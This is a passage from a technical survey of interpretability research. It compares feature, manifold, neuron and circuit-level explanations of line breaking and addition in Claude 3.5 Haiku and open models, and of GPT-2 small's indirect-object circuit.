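The features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but learns one dictionary for several layers. This one had 10 million features. Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph by tracing how the active features influenced one another on the aluminum prompt.

In this graph, features for the length of each token feed into features for the current position in the line. Other features are active on newline tokens and represent the width of earlier lines. The position and width features together activate features for the number of characters remaining in the line. Those features combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature that predicts a line break, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

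A family of features represents each of these quantities. Ten features represent the position in the line, each active over a limited range, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so most positions have two active features. The ranges also get wider further along the line.

### One curve through the same activations

As one feature in the family fades, the next one rises, which suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. To find it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count. This gave 150 vectors, one per count, and a six-dimensional subspace captured 95% of their variance. The vectors formed a single twisting curve within that subspace, and moving along the curve corresponds to moving along the line of text. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold.

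To derive the curve from the features, the team then rebuilt each activation from the ten position features alone and averaged the results for each count. The rebuilt curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Conversely, the features serve as markers along the curve, and the strengths of the two or three active features indicate a position between them.

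The model represents the character count along a curve in several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts apart while their vectors stay similar in length. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over a very wide range of vector lengths. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly after layer 1 ($R^2 = 0.985$), so the probe alone would wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along one straight direction.

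### A circle written in two ways

A made-up example shows how to translate between the two descriptions. Suppose a network represents a position as a point on a circle, at angle $\theta$. We can also describe the point with six features whose directions are spaced 60° apart, at the angles $c_k = 0°, 60°, \dots, 300°$. Let $|\theta - c_k|$ be the shorter way round the circle, and give each feature the strength

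$$f_k(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sin(60° - |\theta - c_k|)}{\sin 60°} & \text{if } |\theta - c_k| < 60° \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each feature is a bump that peaks at its own angle and reaches zero at its neighbours'. To get back to the point, we add up the feature directions, weighted by their strengths:

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = \sum_k f_k(\theta)\,(\cos c_k, \sin c_k)$$

At 20°, the feature at 0° has strength 0.74 and the one at 60° has strength 0.39. Their weighted sum is $(0.94, 0.34)$, the point at 20°. This translation is exact, but the one in Haiku is approximate.

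Interventions need more care, because changing one feature alone may put the network in a state that no position normally produces. Moving the point from 20° to 50° means changing both strengths together, to 0.20 and 0.88. Switching off the feature at 0° instead leaves a short vector that points towards 60° and ends inside the circle.

Steering a language model in a straight line between two points on a curve has a similar effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes moving a model's representation of a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 300 towards one with a mean of 700. On the straight path, the model's predictions were much too spread out by the time the mean reached 500, but moving along the curve kept them close to the intended shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast in several language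 tasks and a video model.

The circle does not determine the features, because twelve bumps would describe it as well as six, as would six bumps starting at 10°. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on points from a circle could keep lowering their loss by dividing the circle among dozens of features. A dictionary might therefore use its capacity on common curves and miss rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues did not see this for line position, where dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the pattern.

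### Comparing position with width

Haiku uses attention heads to calculate how much room is left on a line by comparing the current position with the line width. How strongly a head attends from one token to an earlier one depends on the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. In these heads, the query encodes the position, and the key at a newline token encodes the line width.

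Position and line width each have their own curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a position and the line width of the same value are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other, which raises the similarity to nearly 1. Each position then best matches a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever the line's width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

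The circle shows why the geometric description is simpler. Suppose position is at angle $\theta$, width is at angle $\varphi$, and the head rotates position by $s$ before comparing them. The score, in angles and in features, is

$$\cos(\theta + s - \varphi) = \sum_{j,k} f_j(\theta)\, f_k(\varphi)\, \cos(c_j + s - c_k)$$

The left side describes the head with one number, $s$, while the right side uses 36 weights, one for each pair of features. Someone who sees only the weights may not notice that a single rotation generates them all. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". One dimension would not be enough, because the product of two numbers keeps growing as they grow and doesn't peak where they match.

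Haiku uses several boundary heads with different rotations. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads separates all the values that matter.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the boundary ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time. Some errors arose because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

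### Interventions

Gurnee and colleagues tested the position curve by ablating the subspace that contains it. This greatly increased Haiku's loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. They then changed the apparent position on the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values by replacing one average activation with another:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $\mu_c$ is the average over all tokens at position $c$. The team made this substitution at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the subspace changed whether Haiku started a new line. A similar substitution in a two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the decision.

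The researchers also used the mechanism to find a way to fool the model. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend back to the previous newline, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length drew those heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested left the newline as the top prediction. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters, and the disruption was correlated with how much the counting heads attended to the inserted characters.

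These experiments support the geometric account more directly than the feature account, because they change the subspace or the text, not the features. A joint test would give the ten features the strengths they usually have at another position and check whether Haiku's decision changes in the same way as when the activation moves along the curve.

### What each description adds

The geometry explains why Haiku needs many heads to count characters. A head can only mix and linearly transform its inputs, so it cannot create much curvature alone. Each important head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. Five of these heads predict the position with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raises it to 0.97.

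The team found the geometry through the features. They had first made little progress with probes and activation swaps alone, because they did not know that position and width were separate quantities or that the model stored width only at newlines. The features also cover parts of the computation with no known curve, such as the choice of "aluminum" as the next word.

Features can also preserve distinctions that are lost by averaging over all tokens at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are all active from about 20 to 45 characters. One responds at any line width, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of the line. Neither the feature description nor the curved-surface description covers how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that span several tokens.

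Combining the two descriptions worked largely because the researchers could calculate the relevant variable exactly for every token. They could then plot feature strengths and average activations against the same scale to test whether the descriptions matched. The subspace is also active on most tokens, so unrelated concepts are less likely to share it, and ablating it is less likely to damage something else. A concept such as political bias can't be calculated exactly for every token and isn't active on most of them.

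### Line breaking and countdowns in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis in open-weight models. Pythia-410M predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly and the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%, so size alone does not explain the ability. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the average activations formed a smooth curve, and SAE features were active over limited ranges of positions. Projecting the activations onto the directions of these features nearly reproduced the curve in both models, but less well in GPT-2. This projection is a weaker test than the one in Haiku because it ignores how strongly the features are active. Automatically written descriptions of the features often omitted their role in tracking position.

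Matching curves also appear in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the end approached. On strings of repeated length, the heads' keys traced a curve for the target length, and their queries traced a matching curve for the current position. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The team found the heads by swapping activations and measuring attention outputs, without a feature dictionary, so finding such mechanisms does not always require features.

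An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows a limit of the geometric account. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix for character count in this model, and ablating its three dimensions sharply increased line-breaking errors. They then trained a small set of added weights to make the helix more regular, without training on the model's outputs. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The helix's irregularity therefore does not seem to cause most of the errors, and training on the geometry must also have changed something outside those three dimensions.

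### Finding curves without knowing the variable

For most concepts, nobody has a list of values to average over. The grouping method that Bhalla and colleagues tested on synthetic shapes needs only the activity of SAE features. They record whether each feature $i$ is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit the model

$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $b_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. A positive $w_{ij}$ means that two features tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they tend not to be. Either is a clue that the features share a curve, since features for distant stretches of a curve are rarely active at once.

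In Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups the team already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the SAEs spread each curve over many more features than it had dimensions, and some features responded to several things, which blurred the groups. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method an unreliable workaround until researchers have dictionaries that treat each curve as a unit.

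Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, built a dictionary of roughly this kind for Qwen 3.5, an open language model. The strength of each feature is a weighted sum of squares:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (v_j \cdot x)^2$$

When two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles and have equal weights, one such feature has the same strength everywhere on a circle in their plane, and the coordinates $v_1 \cdot x$ and $v_2 \cdot x$ give the angle. A single feature can therefore replace the six bumps. Dictionaries trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15 to 50% of individual features, but on more than 90% of the overall structure when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave ablation of these features to future work, so it is not yet clear whether Qwen uses the shapes they found.

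## Addition in language models: neurons, helices and lookup features

A language model that completes "36+59=" with "95" writes no intermediate steps, so it must do the calculation internally. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three teams explained how, each using a different decomposition: neurons, a helix in activation space, and transcoder features. The neuron team concluded that the models rely on many memorised rules instead of an algorithm, but the helix team concluded that they do use an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they disagree about at least these two models.

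### Neurons that respond to patterns in the numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In each prompt, the models had to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers from 0 to 300. To find the important components, they replaced each component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measured how far the answer moved towards that prompt's answer.

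In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, "=", where the MLPs produce the answer from about layer 16 onwards. A circuit with six heads and all the MLPs had a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition. Faithfulness stayed high when only about 200 neurons (1.5%) were kept in each of the later MLPs. But this measure divides the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so a circuit that gives a wrong answer a slightly higher logit still scores close to 1.

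The team then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons follow a simple rule and are active when one of the numbers or the result falls in some range, leaves a certain remainder when divided, or has certain digits. Some also raise the logits of the answers that fit the rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and propose that a model answers correctly because many of them each add a little support to the right number.

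An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron most and the prompts the rule covers, so a matched neuron may fit its rule only loosely. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers from 95% by an average of 29 points, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. The models still got most of the covered prompts right, partly because several rules support each answer.

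In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons for several rules at once, choosing the rules that fit each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They concluded that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation at the token for a number $a$ as

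$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. For each period $T$, the number is a point on a circle at the angle $360° \times a/T$. The period-10 circle represents the last digit and the period-2 circle whether the number is even. The remaining coordinate grows steadily with $a$, which stretches the circles into a helix with nine coordinates in total.

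To test the helix fit, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one for the right number. In GPT-J, at the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Using the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and using the first nine principal components raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix directions damaged GPT-J's answers about as much as removing the whole activation.

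Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as small networks do in the clock account of modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to get 80% of the prompts right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

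They could not find out how MLPs 14 to 18 combine the two helices. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

### Lookup features for size and last digit

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=".

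Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit. On the size path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95. They call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, because these features turn a pair of inputs into a property of the sum.

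A feature cannot detect a sum in one step, and this explains why Haiku needs the lookup step. Before its nonlinearity, a feature's input is a part that depends on the first number, $p(a)$, plus a part that depends on the second, $q(b)$. A feature for sums of 5 would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. But

$$\big[p(1) + q(4)\big] + \big[p(2) + q(3)\big] = \big[p(1) + q(3)\big] + \big[p(2) + q(4)\big]$$

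If both totals on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4. A feature for one particular pair of digits avoids this problem.

The team tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as one would expect if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 didn't fit this pattern. Haiku answered 91, but two last digits of 6 would give 92.

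A more specific test used a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998.

These studies do not measure what share of Haiku's addition the features explain. Across general text, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, although the same lookup features had been active.

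### One sum in three decompositions

In the helix account, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is at or near 95 |

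The period-100 circle could in principle identify any sum below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would confuse 95 with 94 or 96. The period-10 circle can distinguish these three because it separates neighbouring numbers by 36°, although it needs the period-100 circle to distinguish 95 from 85.

Haiku's features split addition in the same way. The feature for sums near 92 gives the approximate size, and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 gives the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

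Nikankin and colleagues did not trace this sum, but the types of neuron they describe would be enough to solve it. A neuron for answers between 80 and 110 and another for answers ending in 5 would together favour 85, 95 and 105. A third neuron, for answers between 90 and 100, would favour 95 over the other two.

### How the accounts could agree

We can build a neuron that detects a last digit from the helix. Suppose it adds three waves that all peak at numbers ending in 8:

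$$N(a) = \cos\frac{2\pi(a-8)}{2} + \cos\frac{2\pi(a-8)}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi(a-8)}{10}$$

This sum is 3 if $a$ ends in 8 and at most 0.5 otherwise, so a threshold of 1 makes the neuron active only on numbers ending in 8. The first MLP of Llama 3 8B has a neuron that responds to just these numbers. The period-10 wave alone is much less selective, because it is 1 for numbers ending in 8 and 0.81 for those ending in 7 or 9. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers can use the period-100 wave, which stays high over a long stretch.

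The helix and the lookup features could also be compatible. A feature for 6 and 9 is active when the first number is at 216° on the period-10 circle and the second is at 324°, and it promotes sums at 180°. If a model had one such feature for each of the 100 pairs of digits, the features would together map every pair of points to the point at the sum of their angles. A lookup table could therefore carry out the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not trace in GPT-J. Each feature would cover part of the circle, as each feature for line position covers part of a curve in the same Haiku model.

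Ameisen and colleagues compared their results with the other two accounts. They found features that act as heuristics, and they regard the paths for size and last digit as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the rotation. But they were comparing different networks, because nobody in these studies fitted a helix to Haiku or trained a transcoder on GPT-J.

Even on GPT-J, the neuron and helix accounts cover different ranges of numbers and layers. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99 because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The neuron analysis also starts at layer 17, so it mostly concerns the layers that, in the helix account, read a finished sum.

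This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. GPT-J's neurons add up their inputs before a single nonlinearity, so the argument about sums of 5 applies to them too. A neuron can't detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two separate numbers, so an earlier layer must have combined them. The helix for $a+b$ would provide that combination.

### Where they make different predictions

Some rules do not fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues tested which remainders neurons respond to, and kept 3, 7, 11 and 13 among the divisors that matched at least one neuron. No combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats every seven numbers, so a neuron that reliably detects multiples of 7 must use information from outside the helix. The evidence for such neurons in addition is weak, because the list of divisors covers all four operations and a neuron can count as a match despite many exceptions.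 A clearer case is Haiku's features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which Ameisen and colleagues could not describe with waves.

The accounts also differ on what happens when part of the mechanism fails. If the model can add the last digits 6 and 9 only through one lookup feature, losing that feature should affect sums with those last digits but not 47+28. Losing the period-10 circle should affect the last digit of every sum. Both predictions can be true if the lookup table is complete, because losing the circle would remove the input to every lookup feature.

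The models' natural mistakes do not settle the question. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 about 74% of the time, so the last digit is right but an earlier one is wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that the model was failing to carry, and suspect that the error arises in the final step from the helix to the answer. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong. Both results suggest a problem late in the computation, so they are compatible.

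### An experiment that could decide

The best test would be to remove the helix directions at the last token in GPT-J and check whether the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified still activate in the same patterns. Removing the same number of random directions would serve as a control. If the neurons depend on the helix, their patterns should disappear along with the right answer. The neurons get their information from somewhere else if the patterns survive. Kantamneni and Tegmark's removal experiment measured the model's answers but not the individual neurons.

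Removing directions can also disrupt a network for unrelated reasons, so it would be better to move the number along the helix. To change only the last digit of 36 from 6 to 9, we move three steps around each of the short circles, which is 180° for period 2, 216° for period 5 and 108° for period 10. We leave the period-100 circle and the straight coordinate at 36.

If the accounts agree, last-digit neurons should now respond as if the number ended in 9, while range neurons should still respond as if it were 36. The answer to 36+59 should become 98, the number closest to 95 that ends in 8. This test is the helix version of the feature swap that changed 1995 to 1998 in Haiku. If the answer changes but the last-digit neurons do not respond, the helix controls addition through a route that the neuron account does not include.

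An equally important experiment is the reverse, switching off last-digit neurons in layers 14 to 18. This should distort the period-10 circle for the sum and leave its size mostly intact.

### Neurons that build the circles in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to a joint account of neurons and the helix. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the helix work. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the sum, then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to it. They kept neurons with more than 40% of their output vector's length in the subspace. Only 28 qualified, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP.

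These neurons activate periodically and fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period. When a prompt asks for the time four hours after 18:00, the neurons' output vectors in each plotted group, weighted by activity, add up to an arrow pointing towards 22. On the period-10 circle, for example, the arrow points to 2. Each neuron follows a simple pattern, as in the neuron account, and together the neurons produce the sum's position on a circle, as in the helix account.

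Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in layer 18 instead lowered it only to 86%. This smaller loss was mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, so the damage matched the information those neurons write.

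The study also suggests how a network can combine two helices. Llama's gated neurons each multiply two values, and adding angles requires products of this kind:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

For 36 and 59 on the period-5 circle, the angles are 72° and 288°, so the right side is $0.31 \times 0.31 - 0.95 \times (-0.95)$, or about 1. This is the cosine of 0°, the angle of any multiple of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark had proposed this identity but could not isolate it in GPT-J, whose neurons do not multiply two values.

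Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons take one value from each number when Llama adds hours, weekdays or months. But in plain addition, both values in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the identity is still a hypothesis about how Llama adds. Real neurons also apply a nonlinear function to one of the values.

The circles have a causal effect on more than ordinary sums. Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues could change such answers by moving the activation along circles they had found using plain addition. But they had to make the new signal ten times its normal size, so the circles may not fully control the answer.

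### What remains separate

The joint account covers one layer of one model. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by whether they write to the subspace for the sum, so their results do not show that the thousands of heuristic neurons in the earlier study also read or write circles. They also did not run the test on GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, where the two original accounts overlap.

The helix may also matter less in other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified a 22-dimensional subspace that controls arithmetic answers in Google's Gemma 4 12B. The 11 directions in it that best matched waves recovered only 23% of its effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference may arise because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama writes numbers up to 999 as single tokens.

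Models can also learn different methods of addition depending on how they are trained. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several strategies can work for models trained from scratch on sums with single-token answers, and that which representation forms depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. A correct account of how one network adds may therefore not hold for another.

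None of these studies has connected the lookup features to either of the other accounts within one network. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for trying this, because transcoders for it already exist and Feucht and colleagues have identified neurons and circles for its sums. If Llama has a lookup feature for the last digits 6 and 9, that feature's decoder vector should point towards 5 on the period-10 circle. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 should then change the answer in the same way as moving the first number's last digit from 6 to 9 along the helix.

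## The indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small: heads, subspaces and competing circuit graphs

Researchers have used attention heads, subspaces and circuit graphs to explain how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. These accounts all describe the same behaviour of the same model, so it is easier than with addition to see which parts of an explanation still hold when the units change.

In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. On 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Other studies report lower accuracy, such as 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because they use different prompts or a stricter definition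 of success.

### The account in heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but changed what one head sends directly to a chosen later component, using that head's activity on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the connection mattered. This gave them seven groups of heads:

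| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
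| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and the position has the larger effect. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the signal in those heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

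The circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's logit difference, but it predicts the effect of removing heads less well. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues selected the eight most important of these as backup heads. Before the removal, four of them behaved much like name movers, but one attended mostly to the repeated name. The team suspects that the model learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

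A search for the most damaging sets of heads found further gaps between the circuit and the whole model. Removing some sets from both left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original value. But the circuit helped to predict a failure of the model. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the sentence repeated "John" again.

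### One direction for the position signal

The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so the position signal must pass through the residual stream between them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a single direction that carries it there. They found one candidate by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention between the two names. They found another with distributed alignment search, which used only the model's outputs.

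The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, while random directions would have about 0.03. Swapping the coordinate along the second direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders made the model prefer the wrong name 74.8% of the time. The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts. The S-inhibition heads also write to the second direction.

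The two partial explanations combine successfully. The heads show where the signal comes from and which components use it, and the direction shows how the residual stream represents it. Predictions from each explanation about the other were also correct.

### How a patch can activate an unused pathway

The same kind of search can also find a direction in a component that plays no part in the task. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the correct name comes first and −1 if it comes second, but no later layer uses its output. The second is always 0 on real prompts, although changing it would affect later layers. The layer therefore has no effect on the answer.

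Now take the direction halfway between the two neurons, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, and patch from a source prompt with activation $(1, 0)$ into a base prompt with activation $(-1, 0)$. Their coordinates along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds $1.41v$, which is $(1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now 1, a value it never takes on real prompts, and the output changes. Patching the other way sets it to −1. The output therefore follows the order of the names in the source, as if the layer carried that information. But replacing the whole activation with the source's gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the output unchanged. The parasite features that make gender appear to control verb number work the same way.

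Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found an example in the layer 8 MLP, for which Wang and colleagues had found no significant role. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. The table compares patches to the MLP with patches to the residual stream after the same layer, giving the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the model scores the two names equally on average, and a negative figure means the patch increased the logit difference.

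| What they patched | Residual stream | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| Only the part they ignore | 13.9% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the weights that form the name movers' queries. The part that these weights map to zero still had a small effect, possibly because other heads also read from the residual stream. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on combining a part that the output weights map to zero with a part that they don't.

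Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The signal passes through the MLP's input, so some combination of neurons that has no effect on the MLP's output will probably vary with it. Another combination can change the answer, because the output weights can write in any direction of the residual stream. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

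A similar pattern appears when GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model give a false answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the effect disappeared without the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. This may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it.

### The dispute over the illusion

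In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction can partly rely on those ignored directions.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. An input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal, but its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the whole direction from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along only the second part gives 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

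That result depends on leaving the second part at its original length, about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. The hidden values then become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the direction passes the test. An illusory direction would pass too, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore does not show that the test rejects correct directions, although the general point about real activations still holds.

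Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the MLP made the model prefer the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a behavior, so a patch to one component that removes almost half the logit difference is significant.

It is harder to say what the MLP contains. In the two-neuron example, the coordinates along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ both depend on the order of the names, but their effects on the second neuron always cancel. We can describe the layer as having two signals that cancel or as having no signal that matters. These descriptions make the same claim in different coordinates and predict the same result for every intervention. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second because exact cancellation in every such MLP would be a strange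 coincidence.

For merging, the danger is to treat the direction as evidence that the network normally uses the MLP to pass on position. A merged account would then include a step that the intact network does not need. Several checks can help to avoid this:

- Patch the whole component. If this does nothing but patching one direction inside it works, the direction may be activating an unused pathway.
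- Patch only the part of the direction that later weights read, rescaled to length 1.
- Check that this part varies between real prompts, and that the patched activation resembles real ones.
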